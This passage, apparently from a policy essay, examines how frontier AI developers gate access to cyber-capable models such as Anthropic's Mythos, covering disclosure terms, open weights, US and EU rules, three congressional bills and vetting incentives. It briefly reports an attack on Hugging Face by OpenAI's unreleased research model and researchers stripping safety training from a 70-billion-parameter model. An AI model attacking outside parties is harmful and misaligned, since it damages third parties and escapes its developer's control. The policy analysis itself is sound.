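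Anthropic defended its small circle partly by arguing that members' repairs would benefit other people. Its original terms made this harder by requiring members to keep their discoveries confidential. According to Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting*, critics feared that smaller organisations would remain exposed to flaws that members already knew about. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive that no organisation "should be contractually restricted from warning others".

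Anthropic replied that members had asked for confidentiality in the programme's early stages. It also revised the agreements. Members may now share findings with other companies' security teams, government agencies, industry bodies, open-source maintainers, journalists and the public, as long as they follow responsible disclosure practices.

Some confidentiality is necessary, because if a member publishes an unrepaired flaw, attackers learn about it at the same time as everyone else. Responsible disclosure already deals with this by first warning the people who can fix the flaw. A blanket duty of silence went much further and weakened Anthropic's own case for limiting access. A bank that finds a flaw in a widely used program can protect thousands of others only if it is allowed to tell the program's maintainers.

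### Four policies on access

OpenAI said in April that anyone who meets objective criteria should get access. The best argument for this is that no developer can know in advance who will need a model. Published criteria also let rejected applicants see which ones they didn't meet. But each approved user adds an account that someone could misuse or steal, and objective criteria can still favour established companies.

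Anthropic preferred to give the model to a few organisations first, so that defenders had time to repair critical software. Attackers and defenders look for the same flaws, so whoever gets the model first has an advantage. In August, Anthropic also set up a $35 million fund, in Claude credits, for open-source security, because volunteers maintain much of that software.

Supporters of open release would publish the weights. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, oppose this for the most capable models but acknowledge its benefits. People can run an open model privately and adapt it to neglected languages, outside researchers can audit it, and users depend less on a few companies. Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 is an example, because no provider could refuse the company when it most needed access. The main objection is that publication is irreversible. Toh and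 Jain cite researchers who removed the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter model for less than $200 of computing. Toh and Jain would publish weights for modest educational models, require registration and identity checks as capability rises, and reserve frontier models for vetted organisations.

A developer can also refuse to deploy a model at all. This is the right choice when the harm from one malicious user could outweigh the benefit to all legitimate users, and it avoids relying on imperfect checks. But withholding a model doesn't contain it, as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's unreleased research model showed. And if other developers publish comparable weights within months, defenders will have had no time to prepare.

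### Whether repairs keep up

Much of the disagreement concerns how quickly defenders can repair software. If n organisations each fix r flaws a month, and attackers get a comparable model after L months, the number of flaws closed in time is at most

n × r × L.

In an invented example, 50 large organisations that each fix 40 flaws a month fix 12,000 in six months, while 1,000 smaller organisations that each fix only 10 a month fix 60,000. This favours wide access for software that organisations maintain themselves. Wide access works less well for a shared open-source component, where a handful of maintainers have to approve every fix. Giving the model to another thousand companies may produce a thousand copies of the same report, which will take up the maintainers' time. Narrow access with money for maintainers is the better policy there.

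Neither calculation is much use if most of the reported flaws aren't real. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, tested Mythos Preview and found that it could combine several minor flaws into a serious attack but also produced many false alarms for people to check, especially in programs written in C and C++. Computing reports that Cloudflare recommended layered defences, which limit how far an intruder can get through an unfixed flaw. An organisation with good layered defences can survive a slow repair, so it depends less on patching flaws before attackers exploit them.

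The head start L is also uncertain. If it fell from Epoch AI's estimate of 6–7 months to a few weeks, the case for open release would be stronger, because the gate would delay defenders almost as long as attackers. The case for refusing to deploy depends more on how many malicious users get through the checks, which no developer knows.

### Who makes the rules now

For most users, the company decides. It writes the criteria, judges the application and can withdraw access later.

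The main US policy is an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) opens by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation", and the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) describes its framework for deploying frontier models as voluntary. According to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the government gets up to 30 days with a covered model before the developer gives other trusted partners early access. A draft in May had allowed up to 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14.

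A rejected applicant has no rights to enforce under a voluntary framework. The framework also did not prevent the export control directive ten days later. Officials now help review every applicant to Anthropic's highest cyber tier, so government judgement matters most where the model is least restricted. No statute written for the purpose sets out how officials should make these decisions. At the end of June, Anthropic asked for such rules to become law and apply equally to all frontier developers.

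The European Union treats gates as a way for developers to reduce risk. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and developers can show by other means that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's enforcement powers under the Act begin on 2 August 2026, according to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission says the code's safety chapter applies only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models.

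That chapter lists staged access among its examples of safety measures, as the law firm BCLP notes. Another law firm, Gilbert + Tobin, summarises staged access as first letting registered users reach the model through the developer's servers, then widening access after monitoring has gone well. The code thus supports both restricting access and gradually widening it. It does little for a European researcher whom Anthropic has turned down, since a measure for limiting risk doesn't oblige a company to admit anyone.

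### Three bills in Congress

As of 4 December 2026, Congress was considering three serious proposals on frontier AI, none of which had become law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests the models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
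| Safety standards and release | No binding federal standards, but the government could block dangerous models | Every advanced model would need approval before release | Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block release |

The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws. FRONTIER began as a bipartisan bill, which Rep. Jay Obernolte's office announced on 23 July in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Obernolte, a Republican, has not formally joined the revised version. Schiff introduced MONITOR on 3 December, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. SAFE AI is still a discussion draft, and it is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, Maloy.

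The bills mainly regulate developers and their models, so companies would probably keep deciding which individual testers or biologists to admit. MONITOR could still change gates substantially, because a regulator that must approve each release could allow a version like Fable for the public and require vetting for a version like Mythos. Hashim and colleagues describe the bill as formalising what the administration already does. A formal licence would at least give companies a known procedure, which Anthropic lacked in June.

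SAFE AI would be the slowest to take full effect. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would start after 18 months, more than twice the seven months Anthropic took to go from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.2.

### Independent verifiers and appeals

Toh and Jain consider three ways to assign access tiers. Developers can do it themselves, which is fast but leaves nobody to check their work. Regulators have more authority but move slowly and set coarse thresholds. Toh and Jain prefer an independent body that publishes the criteria, the evidence each tier requires and the conditions of access.

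Andrew Freedman, co-founder of the organisation Fathom, supports the FRONTIER Act and wants a competitive market of verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes, according to a statement carried by Capitol Releases. Competition could keep fees low and methods up to date. But if developers choose and pay their verifiers, the most lenient one may win the most business, so accountability would have to include a real penalty for approving an unsafe system. The White House's SI Force, a task force on advanced AI, has already told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December.

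These proposals mostly concern verifying models and developers, but an independent body could also vet users. A small testing firm could then prove its identity and competence once and show the result to every developer. The body could also compare refusal rates between groups and notice if independent applicants were failing too often. But its mistakes would be more serious than a single developer's, because one wrong refusal could shut a firm out of every leading model.

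That makes appeals important. Applicants rejected from Anthropic's cyber programme can apply again after seven days, which helps if a document was missing. If the reviewer misjudged the evidence, a second application to the same company may produce the same result. A better appeal would go to someone who took no part in the first decision, with a reason and a deadline. Developers have some cause to keep reasons vague, since forgers can learn from a detailed explanation what to change. They could still tell the applicant which claim failed, such as competence or authority, without revealing how they check it. For the highest tier, part of the reason may be government intelligence that nobody can disclose to the applicant, and the only real remedy would be an independent reviewer with a security clearance.

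The SAFE AI outline promises due process (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The promise appears alongside duties for frontier laboratories, so it probably protects developers from the government. In that case, a researcher refused access by a developer would need a separate right.

### The gatekeeper's commercial interest

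Forlini reports that OpenAI sees defensive cybersecurity sales as a critical source of revenue. That gives the company much more reason to admit paying customers than to spend an hour vetting a volunteer who will never buy much.

The earlier condition for unlocking weighed the benefit B to a legitimate user against the harm H from a malicious one. A company that thinks only of its own accounts will compare its profit M on a legitimate user with D, the part of the harm that it would have to pay for. It gains from unlocking when

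p/(1 − p) < M/D.

Suppose access is worth $1,000 to a legitimate user and earns the company $200, while a malicious user does $5 million in harm and costs the company $100,000. The company would accept odds of malice up to 1 to 500, but unlocking benefits society only if the odds are below 1 to 5,000, so the company's limit would be ten times too high. If the law made the company pay the full $5 million, it would accept odds only up to 1 to 25,000 and would turn away many people whom society would gain from admitting.

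Liability doesn't automatically make access decisions fair. Helton compares access programmes with bank checks, which became stricter after US law made banks liable for what criminal customers did with their money. He wonders whether AI companies are vetting users partly to protect themselves in court. SAFE AI would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, which covers an attack like the one on Hugging Face more clearly than deliberate misuse by a customer. If Congress or the courts extend liability to misuse, companies will have a stronger reason to refuse anyone with unusual documents, but they will face no matching penalty for wrongly refusing someone.
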